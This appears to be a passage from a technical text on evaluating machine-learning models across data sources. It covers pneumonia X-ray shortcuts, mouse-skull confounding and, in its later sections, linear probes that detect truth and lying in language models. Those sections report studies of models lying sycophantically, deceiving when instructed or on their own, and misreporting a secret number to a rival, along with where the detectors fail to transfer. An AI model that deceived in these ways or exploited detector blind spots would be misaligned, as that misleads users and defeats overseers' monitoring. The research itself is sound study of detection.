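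The cause is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to shortcuts. One simple alternative, that better models lean toward one of the two answers, fits badly because normal X-rays made up almost the same share of the subset (39%) as of the full data (38%). Differences in labelling could also explain the reversal. If the new hospital system labelled some kinds of image differently from the four training datasets, the models that had best learned the familiar labels would do worst on those images. Models that combine vision and language, used without any training on the task, showed no reversal, with a correlation of 0.94 on the X-ray subset. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since the familiar and new images may have been equally new to those models, or equally present in their training data.

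Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A negative correlation means only that models with better overall scores tend to do worse on the subset, and at −0.3 there are many exceptions.

### Checking a model for hidden reversals

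The check starts with writing down the groups before anyone looks at the scores, because the choice of groups can change the conclusion. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares the lengths of successful and failed runs for 19 coding agents. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, the ones that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6). The results differ because hard tasks lead to long runs whatever the outcome, and agents fail more often on hard tasks. Long runs are therefore associated with failure when grouped by agent, but with success when grouped by task. Someone deciding whether to stop a run should group by task, because the task is already fixed by then.

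Trying every column of a table as a possible grouping can find the same reversal more than once. When Yang and colleagues searched real datasets automatically, between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals they found were duplicates of others. For example, if each hospital owns one scanner, splitting by hospital and splitting by scanner will find the same reversal, which should be counted only once.

The next step is to compare the pooled score with the score inside the groups. For a classifier, this means averaging the AUCs of the groups that have both labels and reporting λ alongside the average. A baseline that gives every example its group's label rate is also worth scoring. If the baseline's pooled AUC is close to the model's, the pooled AUC is no evidence that the model can rank examples inside a group. For a regression, the equivalents are R² in each group, measured against that group's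 own mean, and the slope after subtracting each group's averages from x and y.

Shuffling the group labels and repeating the calculation tests whether the calculation itself lowers the AUC inside groups. Shuffled groups have the same sizes as the real ones but random members, so the average AUC inside them should be close to the pooled AUC. If the AUC drops inside the real groups but not the shuffled ones, the drop is due to the groups. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which studies what tissue slides reveal about patients' demographics, includes this control when it compares pooled AUC with AUC inside clusters of similar diagnoses.

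The next step is to check each group separately for reversed signs, because opposite signs cancel in an average. For a regression, this means fitting the slope of each important input in every group and comparing its direction with the pooled slope. For a classifier, it means looking for groups with an AUC below 0.5, as happens with one dataset in a later section on transfer between groups.

Some reversals will appear by chance. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.6 in each of forty projects, and each project has 1,000 changes, 20 of them buggy. Each project then has roughly a 6% chance of a measured AUC below 0.5, so we would expect two or three of the forty to look reversed even though none is.

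The simplest protection is to require stronger evidence from each group when there are many. To keep the chance of any false alarm among forty groups below 5%, each group has to pass a test at the 0.05/40 = 0.00125 level, so its estimate must lie about 3.2 standard errors from 0.5 instead of the usual 1.96. This is too strict for thousands of groups, so researchers usually limit the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag. The study of 6,825 genes set this limit at 5%, so about 30 of the 598 genes it flagged could be false alarms, far fewer than the 195 with the wrong sign.

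If there are enough data, a better protection is to look for reversals in one part of the data and test them in another. Movahhedrad and colleagues split their answers into two halves, keeping questions about the same story together. In the half they searched, they found 62 pairs of methods in which one method won on all four tasks but lost under some mixture. With the same mixtures, 55 of the 62 also reversed in the other half, so chance was not the main explanation. But only 13 of the 62 reversed under all three definitions of a correct answer that they tried, so the check is worth repeating with any other reasonable way of labelling the data.

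They also derived intervals that hold for all comparisons and all mixtures at once. By their formula, covering 595 comparisons of four groups makes the intervals only about 44% wider than covering one, but the intervals are wide even for one. In a simulation with three groups and a true reversal of 0.04 in AUC, the method confirmed the reversal in none of 500 runs with 2,000 examples per group, in 32 runs with 8,000, and in all 500 with 32,000. Most hospitals and software projects have far fewer examples than that, so they often won't be able to confirm or rule out a small reversal.

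## Checking whether the model predicts from the source of the data

X-rays carry traces of the scanner, staff and software that produced them. A neural network can learn to recognise these traces and use them as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, but this helps only if pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Much of the concern in medical imaging about models predicting from the source of the data goes back to Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labeled "pneumonia", and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They kept a third collection, from Indiana University's patient network, for testing.

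On new X-rays from the two training hospitals together, the network's AUC was 0.931. Within Mount Sinai it was 0.805, and within the NIH 0.733. A ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Such a *source-only baseline* takes no training at all when there are two sources. By the pair-counting arithmetic of the previous section,

source-only AUC = ½ × (1 + share of positives from the high-rate source − share of negatives from the high-rate source)

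Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the other X-rays, which gives 0.86.

At Indiana the network's AUC was 0.815, far below its pooled score of 0.931 but above those of networks trained only on data from Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725). Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences between the three networks are uncertain, but there is no sign here that pooling made the network worse at a new hospital. However, the pooled score greatly overstated how well the network would do there.

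To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The source-only figures below come from the formula above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Source-only AUC | Network's AUC, both hospitals pooled | Network's AUC, Indiana |
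|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the pooled score accurately predicted performance at Indiana. With unequal rates, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The fall is less certain than the rise, because each Indiana score has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

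Networks can identify the source of an image from many parts of it. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly named the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image, but other areas also revealed the source. In NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each sufficient on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

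A single hospital can also contain several data sources. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, but the researchers learned this only after looking through the images by hand. Breaking the results down by hospital would not have revealed this shortcut.

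### Mouse skulls from 23 studies

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) gives the most thorough account of such a shortcut. Schuler and Schuler used a public collection of 5,814 three-dimensional X-ray scans of the skulls of mutant and control mice, drawn from 23 studies. They trained a neural network to tell mutants from controls, using a random split and a test set of 211 mice of each kind.

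The network was right for 87.2% of the test mice. A classifier given only the name of the study had a balanced accuracy of 87.4%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on controls and the accuracy on mutants, so it equals ordinary accuracy on this test set.)

The study name predicts whether a mouse is a mutant so well because of how biologists collect mice. Four of the studies surveyed natural genetic variation and contributed only controls. Others contributed only mutants. The studies that contributed both had about four mutants for every control. A rule that labels a skull a mutant if its study contained any mutants, and a control otherwise, gets 369 of the 422 test mice right. The other 53 are controls from studies that also contributed mutants.

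The network's errors are better evidence that it used the source than the two similar scores are, since a network that detected mutant skull shapes could also be right 87% of the time. The network classified 68% of the controls from studies with mutants as mutants (36 of 53), but only 4% of the controls from the four control-only studies (7 of 158). It gave most of the misclassified controls a probability above 0.99 of being mutants, so moving the cut-off could not correct those errors.

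The network may have recognised the mice's ancestry more than anything about the scans. It misclassified every control from a study with mutants that belonged to the family of C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain. Strain is a biological trait, but not the one the label refers to. Schuler and Schuler therefore count three kinds of information as part of the source: how the laboratory made the scan, how the study chose its animals, and the animals' genetic background, age and sex.

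The second task was to name the mutated gene. A network trained on 633 mutants with 16 gene labels chose the correct label for 84.8% of 132 test mice. In six of its 20 errors, it confused members of one gene family with each other, and in five it confused labels linked to a single regulatory region of the DNA. A biologist could easily take this pattern as evidence that the network had learned how related mutations shape the skull.

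A simpler explanation would be that the network recognises the study and strain, then guesses among the labels found there. Each of the 16 labels came from only one study, and a study usually examines related genes together, so a network guessing this way would confuse related genes. In 18 of the 20 errors, the network chose another label from the same study and strain. If it had chosen wrong labels at random, about two of the 20 would have come from the same study and strain.

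The shortcut is in the data, so any method that can identify the study can use it, with or without deep learning. A standard method that uses only the positions of 94 landmarks on the skull had a balanced accuracy of 82.9% on the first task but was close to guessing on the studies with both kinds of mice.

### Six checks, in order

Schuler and Schuler turn their audit into a procedure of six checks that needs only the model's predictions and a record of where each example came from. None of the checks is new, but together they show how much of the model's score the data source could explain.

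1. Tabulate the labels against the sources before training anything. In the gene task, knowing the study removes 69% of the uncertainty about the label. The table shows that a shortcut exists and at what level to test for it (here, study and strain together), but not whether the model uses it.
2. Train a classifier on the source alone, and another on everything recorded about the source, and use their scores as the benchmark in place of guessing. For the gene labels, the recorded details (study, strain, sex, age group, treatment and the number of mutated gene copies) gave 72.0%, against the network's 84.8%. Leave out any detail that defines the label. The number of mutated copies reveals whether a mouse is a mutant, so the researchers did not use it in the first task. The network's lead of 12.8 points does not mean that the other 72 points came from the source, because skull shape could predict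 the same labels.
3. Score the model within each source. On the nine studies that had both mutants and controls in the test set, the network's AUC was 0.73, against 0.992 on all the others. Even 0.73 includes comparisons between studies. Within the three studies that had more than five test controls, the AUC was 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.
4. Measure how much probability the model gives to labels from the example's own source. The gene network gave them 98.8% on average. A perfect gene detector would do the same, so this figure alone cannot show that the network recognised the study. The most useful cases are errors that cross from one source to another, and there were only two.
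5. Compare the errors with those that the sources alone would produce. Of the 120 possible pairs of gene labels, eight share a study and strain. The network confused all eight pairs at least once, but only two of the other 112. If the errors follow the sources this closely, their biological plausibility is no evidence that the model learned biology.
6. Interpret a pattern in the errors only if it appears in both the validation and the test data. In the test data, the network often mistook the gene Spry4 for its relatives Spry1 and Spry2. In the validation data, it was Spry2 that it mistook for the others. Most labels had fewer than ten test mice, so such patterns can easily be noise. Agreement between the two sets would still not be a replication, because both come from the same studies.

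The first three checks also work when the model predicts a number, but the other three require categories. All six depend on good records. The mouse collection does not record which of three scanners produced each scan, so nobody can check whether the network recognised the scanner. Schuler and Schuler set no threshold for when a link between source and label is too strong. Their collection is also an extreme case, so it is unclear how well the checks work when the link is weak.

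### Evaluating within the source

A stronger version of the third check is to retrain on a dataset built so that the recorded source cannot predict the label. Schuler and Schuler discarded studies without both controls and mutants, grouped the remaining mice by study, strain and age group, and kept equal numbers of controls and mutants of each sex in every group. This left 924 mice in 16 groups from seven studies. A classifier given only the matched details did no better than guessing, as intended.

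Within these groups, the retrained network had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on its random starting point, and the best landmark method had 0.72. So mutants and controls can still be partly told apart within a study. It is less clear that the difference is in skull shape, since a study may have scanned its mutants and controls on different days or machines. The network's lead over the landmark method is also uncertain (0.047 in one paired comparison, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.120).

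When the researchers held out whole studies, the network's average AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.65, no better than the simpler methods. In most studies the mutants' skulls were smaller than the controls' or of similar size, but in one study, of the gene Shh, they were distinctly larger. The network could separate mutants from controls in that study if it had trained on Shh mice, but its AUC dropped to 0.5 or below when the study was held out. Matching had therefore removed the shortcut without creating a relationship that holds in every study. Schuler and Schuler point out that a failure to transfer does not show that the remaining signal is an artefact, because different mutations can change the skull in different ways.

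Models can be evaluated within sources without discarding data. Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling (2026) did this in *Transfer learning for T-cell response prediction* for models that predict whether a peptide, a short piece of protein, will provoke an immune response. Their 35,611 peptides come from different viruses, bacteria and human proteins, and some of these sources have mostly positive labels while others have mostly negative ones, so a model could use the source as a shortcut. The molecules that present peptides to immune cells also come in many variants, each favouring peptides with a particular pattern, so a model could use the variant as a shortcut too.

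The researchers calculated a separate AUC for every combination of one source and one variant, then averaged these with

AUC = Σ w_G × AUC_G / Σ w_G

Here w_G is the weight of combination G. A peptide that several variants can present appears in several combinations, so each peptide counts as 1 divided by the number of combinations it belongs to, and w_G is the sum of these values over the peptides in G. This gives every peptide the same total influence on the average.

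Holding either the source or the variant fixed lowered the AUC by 0.06, and holding both fixed lowered it by a further 0.07. The model had used both shortcuts, so adjusting for only one would have left much of the inflation in place. Among peptides that did provoke a response, the model also tended to give higher scores to those from a herpesvirus whose peptides were mostly labeled positive than to those from a poxvirus whose peptides were mostly labeled negative.

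### Recognising the source and using it

A common test for shortcuts is to train a second classifier to identify the data's source from the model's internal activations, as Fomin did for prompt detectors. A high score is weak evidence that the model predicts from the source. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a classifier can identify the site of a brain scan from the activations of untrained networks. Scans from different sites differ, so almost any transformation of them will differ too. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites work showing that a model can encode such an attribute without relying on it, and therefore measures encoding and reliance separately.

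*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a better test in a study of four public collections of chest X-rays, which have nine labels, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Disease rates varied widely between the collections. Fluid in the lungs, for example, appeared in 26.0% of X-rays in one and 1.2% in another.

The test starts from a rule that predicts disease for every patient in the hospital with the higher disease rate and no disease for every patient in the other. The rule is right about the ill patients in the first hospital and the healthy patients in the second. Compton and colleagues call these patients the shortcut group and everyone else the leftover group. They then compare a model trained on one hospital with a model trained on both. If the second model uses the shortcut, it should be more accurate than the first on the shortcut group and less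 accurate on the leftover group. Using genuine signs of disease should not lower accuracy on either group. Both models are tested on the same examples, so the comparison isn't distorted if the leftover group is harder.

The mouse data allow only a cruder version of this check, using one model. The network was right for 95% of the 369 mice that the study-based rule got right, but for only 32% of the other 53.

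### When a second hospital makes things worse

Compton and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in 108 settings, one for each combination of a disease and an ordered pair of hospitals. They tested both models on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups (ill and healthy patients at each hospital). Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

Adding training data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. This is surprising because the added data came from a hospital that was also in the test. When the researchers cut the two-hospital training set to the size of the one-hospital set, so that extra data could not help, the figure rose to 51%.

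In 37 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data hurt, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group. The worst of the four groups was among the leftover examples in 44 of those 47 settings, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings where adding the data helped.

Part of the harm may come from the model predicting disease less often at every hospital, rather than from the shortcut. Training on an added hospital with few cases tends to have this effect, which lowers accuracy on ill patients even if the model cannot tell the hospitals apart. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 0.16, which suggests that the worst group usually consisted of ill patients whom the model missed. Worst-group accuracy tended to fall more when the added hospital had relatively few cases, but either explanation could account for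 this. Comparing AUCs within each hospital would help to separate the two explanations, because AUC does not depend on the cut-off for predicting disease.

The obvious remedy is to balance the disease rates across hospitals. Compton and colleagues did this by removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. Of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45, but the balanced model beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33. Of the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26. Some of the improvement may come from the higher overall disease rate that balancing produces, since this makes a model more likely to predict disease.

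Balancing sometimes hurts partly because it leaves less training data. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced training sets of equal size, balancing hurt in 16% of settings, down from 27%.

The other reason is that balancing cannot remove features that mix the source with the disease. Suppose that illness and hospital B's scanner each add one unit of brightness to an image. In balanced data, an image with brightness 0 shows a healthy patient in hospital A, and an image with brightness 2 shows an ill patient in hospital B. At brightness 1, the patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. The model learns that brighter images mean illness, which is true on average. If it is later used on a population in which nearly all the ill patients are in hospital A and nearly all the healthy ones are in hospital B, almost every image has brightness 1, and the model can't tell the ill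 patients from the healthy ones.

Balancing removed the overall link between hospital and illness, but among images with brightness 1 the hospital still determines the diagnosis. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained on balanced data can do worse in a new population than one that ignores the inputs. It is guaranteed not to do worse only if, in balanced data, the source adds no information about the label once the features the model uses are known.

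The mixing does no harm if the model can identify the source exactly, because it can then subtract the source's effect. Compton and colleagues cite one result that fits this, though it concerns only one label out of nine. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the hospital was harder to identify from the activations of that label's models (93% accuracy, against about 99%).

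### When using the source is legitimate

If next year's patients will come from the same hospitals, a hospital's high rate of pneumonia is useful information. By the earlier calculation for projects with different bug rates, an X-ray that should get a probability of 50% at Mount Sinai should get about 2% at the NIH if pneumonia looks the same in both, so a model that ignored the hospital would be badly calibrated. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that adds information about the outcome in training but adds none when the model is in use. By that definition, the source is not a shortcut as long as it keeps predicting the label.

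People who defend a pooled score in this way usually add that the sources must keep the same proportions. That condition matters for the score. If all of next year's X-rays came from Mount Sinai, the AUC of the network that Zech and colleagues trained would be about 0.805 instead of 0.931, although the network itself had not changed. The predictions themselves depend on other conditions:

- Every future case comes from a source that was in the training data.
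- Each source keeps roughly the same label rate.
- The label means the same thing in every source.

The third condition is easy to miss. Zech and colleagues extracted the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports with software that also counted pneumonia mentioned only as a possibility, a looser standard than in the other two collections. Part of the gap between the 34.2% and 1.2% pneumonia rates therefore reflects this difference in labelling, and a model that exploits that part is predicting how the software assigns labels.

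Even when all these conditions hold, a doctor choosing among patients at Mount Sinai still needs the AUC within that hospital. For the mouse skulls, recognising the source is useless because every skull already comes with its study's name.

If knowing which hospital the data came from is legitimately useful, it is safer to give the model the hospital as a recorded input. A network that infers the hospital from a scanner's marks may give wrong probabilities when the hospital replaces the scanner. But if the model must work in new hospitals, *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* recommends excluding predictors that identify the site, such as a hospital's watermark on its ECGs, before training.

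Schuler and Schuler likewise accept a random split as a test of how well a model works on new samples from the same contributors, but not as evidence that it detects the condition itself or will work on new sources.

### When each label comes from one source

*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) describes a research team that wants to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people by their gene activity. The team has data only from patients, so it adds a public dataset of healthy volunteers. Differences between the datasets that come from the laboratory then predict the label as well as those that come from the cancer.

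Because each source has only one label, no analysis of these data alone can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the cancer. The model can't be evaluated within a source, and the labels can't be balanced within one. Holding out a source removes a whole label from training, and subtracting the difference between the datasets also subtracts the effect of the cancer. Soneson and colleagues simulated data in which no gene differed between the two groups. Cross-validation gave a roughly unbiased estimate of performance only if the groups were evenly spread across the laboratory batches. When they were not, ComBat, a widely used correction tool, did not fix the estimate.

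*Meffil* illustrates how large the effect can be in real data on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA. It compared blood from newborns' umbilical cords with blood from adolescents twice. When both kinds of sample came from one project that had randomised them across batches, it found 14 differences in methylation. When the cord blood came from another project, so that age and batch coincided, it found 38,950, including only seven of the original 14. This was after a normalisation step meant to remove technical differences.

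Some testing is still possible if each dataset has only one label or each label appears in only one dataset, but not both. Fomin's datasets each have a single label, so labels cannot be compared within a dataset, but each label appears in several datasets, so holding out whole datasets still works. In the mouse data, no gene label appears in more than one study, so held-out studies cannot test the gene network, but ten of the 16 labels share a study with others and can be compared there. The other six are each the only label in their study. The network classified all of their test mice correctly, but we cannot tell from the collection whether it recognised the mutations or the studies.

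Large public archives have the same problem. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, which holds tissue slides from more than 140 institutions, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). The code therefore identifies the diagnosis. Researchers can compare cancers within an institution only if it supplied more than one, under different codes.

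Knowledge from outside the data can rule out some explanations. For example, the landmark method for mouse skulls does not use the brightness of the scans, so differences in brightness cannot explain its results. To address the remaining explanations, researchers need to collect different data. Schuler and Schuler ask each study to deposit similar numbers of controls and mutants, and to record which animals are related and which scans were made together. They also ask archives to publish a table of labels against sources, so that researchers can see the overlap before training a model.

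## Testing transfer from each group to every other

Researchers can find out which groups share a relationship by training a separate model on each group and testing every model on every group. The results fill a *transfer matrix*, a table with a row for each training group and a column for each test group. For the 11 software projects of Kamei and colleagues, the matrix has 121 cells. The 11 diagonal cells test each model on its own project, so they require examples kept out of training, while the other 110 measure transfer between projects.

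Cells in the same column are comparable because they share the same test data, but cells in the same row are not, because some test groups are harder than others. An AUC of 0.80 is good if a model trained on the target group gets 0.82, but poor if that model gets 0.99. Some papers swap the rows and columns, so a reader should check which of them represents the training groups.

The matrix covers only models trained on one group. Adding two pooled models for each target gives four kinds of training data to compare on the same test examples:

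| Training data | What the score on the target estimates |
|---|---|
| The target group only | How well a model can do with examples from that group |
| One other group | Whether the rule learned in that group carries over |
| All groups but the target | How a pooled model will do in a new group |
| All groups together | How well one rule can serve groups that supplied training data |

The third is the held-out-group evaluation. The gap between it and the last row measures how much the target's own examples help a pooled model, and the gap between the first row and the last measures how much performance is lost by sharing one rule. Both gaps partly reflect training set size, so it is worth repeating the comparison with the larger sets cut down, as Compton and colleagues did with their hospitals.

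### The dispute over a universal truth direction

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether a single linear probe can tell true from false statements across all kinds of text. Such a probe calculates the score θ·h + b from the model's activations h, a list of several thousand numbers. The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and statements further along it count as more likely to be true. If one direction worked everywhere, developers could use a single detector for many kinds of false output.

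Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the early case for a universal direction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first showed that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models answer truthfully, was right 82% of the time on new examples from TruthfulQA but only 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the language model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight.

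Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, set aside three kinds (sentence completion, short-answer questions and summaries), and trained on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen kinds rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, since about ten examples from each were enough for good results. They also defined two easier tests, one where training includes other datasets of the same kind as the target, and one where it also includes the target dataset itself.

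An accuracy of 70% on new kinds of task is real transfer, though it is only about seven points better than asking the model. Part of that accuracy may come from recognising machine-written answers. In many of the text-generation datasets, the correct answers came from the dataset and GPT models wrote the false ones, so a probe that detected machine-written text could gain accuracy on all of them.

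Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a language model's own answer was right, using seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to one another, but the biology and arithmetic sets were isolated. Training on the six other sets still gave a much lower AUC than training on the target set. A more complex detector, which routes each example to some of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe, even when the researchers chose its settings using results on the target set.

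However, a linear probe trained on all seven sets together did nearly as well as the probes trained on each set alone. Azizian and colleagues call the different geometries "irreconcilable", which seems too strong given this result. The probes failed when they had to predict a set that supplied no training data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the two sides. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, a model changes its answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and is labeled a "lie". The main results are for Llama-3.3-70B.

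| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Any one kind of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| Everything together | Each dataset | close to the best single-dataset probe |

The AUC of 0.28 may partly reflect a difference in what the label means, as with the hospitals that counted pneumonia differently. In the expectation-inverted data, false statements count as honest, so a probe that learned to recognise literal truth there would rank ordinary statements backwards.

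Transfer also depends on the language model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before its training as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterward. A transfer matrix is therefore out of date once developers train the model further. The good transfer among the five kinds of truth is probably also slightly overstated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and other settings by how well probes transferred among those five.

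Transfer depends on the kind of change between groups as much as on its size. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus* (2026) reports that truth probes mostly still work when the style of language changes but fail on negated statements and on text from another collection.

### Choices that change a cell

Transfer between two groups can work better in one direction than in the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares cases where a model deceives on its own with cases where the prompt tells it to. At layer 35, a probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception and 93% accurate on new spontaneous cases. A probe trained on instructed deception was 87% accurate on spontaneous deception. At layers 20 and 25, accuracy was 87% and 82% from spontaneous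 to instructed deception, but exactly 50% at both layers in reverse. However, the probes for instructed deception were trained on activations from the prompt and tested on activations from the response, so the gap may come from the position in the text as well as from the kind of deception.

Another easily overlooked choice is how to scale the activations. Researchers usually subtract each activation's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training a probe. When they test on another group, they can reuse the training group's means and deviations or calculate new ones from the test group. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that this choice changed the results by up to 0.11 for one language model, although the average differences were 0.04 or less. The training group's values are the right ones for predicting performance in use, because a user with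 only a few cases from a new group cannot calculate that group's means.

Cut-offs can transfer even worse than rankings, as one did for the detector of facial movements. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six question sets and tried to keep it from approving more than 30% of wrong answers in the seventh. With the default cut-off, it approved 34% of them on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A method designed for data from several groups cut the average to 9%, but the probe then approved only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%.

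### Similarity between fitted probes

Researchers often explain a transfer matrix by comparing the fitted models directly. For two linear probes with weights w_A and w_B, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Azizian and colleagues found that it was below 0.5 for most pairs of question sets and above 0.7 for two sets that transferred well. More similar probes lost less AUC when tested on each other's data, but the relationship was loose (R² = 0.35).

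"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which give most activations a weight of exactly zero, and found that probes for different question sets mostly relied on different activations. This is weak evidence of different rules, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe keeps only some of them, and which ones it keeps can be nearly arbitrary.

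A low cosine does not imply poor transfer either. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most of their pairs, including the pair with an AUC of 0.99. The reason is that activations vary a lot along fewer than 100 directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Weights on the quiet directions barely affect any score, but they count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the target group's activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together:

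weighted similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 1 and 0.0001. If probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has weights (1, −5), their cosine is −0.92, so they appear nearly opposite. But their weighted similarity is 0.995, and they rank examples almost identically.

The weighted similarity predicted the AUC in the matrix with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is partly expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target's examples. The variance of a probe's scores on the target data is w · Σw, and the covariance between two probes' scores is w_A · Σw_B. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect, as it was in every dataset here, another probe does well on the target to the extent that its scores agree with the target probe's scores.

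The measure therefore cannot predict transfer to a new group, because it needs a probe already trained on that group. Training that probe takes labelled examples, and anyone who has those can test the other probe on them directly. The measure is useful for explaining a transfer matrix after the fact and for finding sets of groups whose rules agree.

### Two ways for joint training to succeed

Ying and colleagues found that probes failed to transfer between some groups, but that one probe trained on all the groups worked well on each one. Two very different situations can produce this pattern.

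Suppose an activation vector has three numbers. In group 1, the first number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the others are 0. Group 2 follows the same pattern with the second number, and group 3 with the third. A probe trained on group 1 gives every statement in group 2 the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5. A probe trained on groups 1 and 2 learns to add the first two numbers and has an AUC of 1 in both. But it has only combined two separate rules, so its AUC in group 3 is 0.5.

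Now suppose that the first number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every group, while the second varies. In group 1, the second number is also +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, so a probe trained there gives both numbers equal weight. In group 2, the second number is −2 for true statements and +2 for false ones. The probe scores true statements there 1 − 2 = −1 and false ones +1, so its AUC is 0. Using the first number alone would work in every group. Training on both groups leads the probe to this rule, because the second number is higher for true statements in group 1 and for false ones in group 2.

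Two groups may therefore share a rule even if transfer between them fails, because the training data may not have distinguished the shared rule from a local one. A probe that succeeds after training on every group may also fail on a new group, as in the first example. Researchers have to leave whole groups out of training to tell the two situations apart.

Azizian and colleagues' results resemble the first example. Adding up the weights of their seven separate probes gave about the same AUC as training one probe on all the data, as one would expect if each probe's direction hardly affected scores on the other probes' question sets. Ying and colleagues argue that both kinds of direction exist. They found directions that separated true from false in all their datasets. After removing these from the activations, they could still train probes that worked in one dataset and were near chance in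 the others. They also warn that even a broadly trained detector may fail on a new type of deception.

Broad training seems to help with new groups. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of false statements. The probes reached AUCs of at least 0.81 on seven of eight new test models, but 0.63 on the eighth.

### When truth coincides with something else

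An experiment in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) closely resembles the second example. The prompt gives a language model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the secret number from the activations, using only conversations with allies, and tested it on conversations with rivals. For a Gemma model trained to play the game, the AUC was 0.006. The probe's scores separated the two numbers almost perfectly but in reverse order, so the activations still contained information about the secret number.

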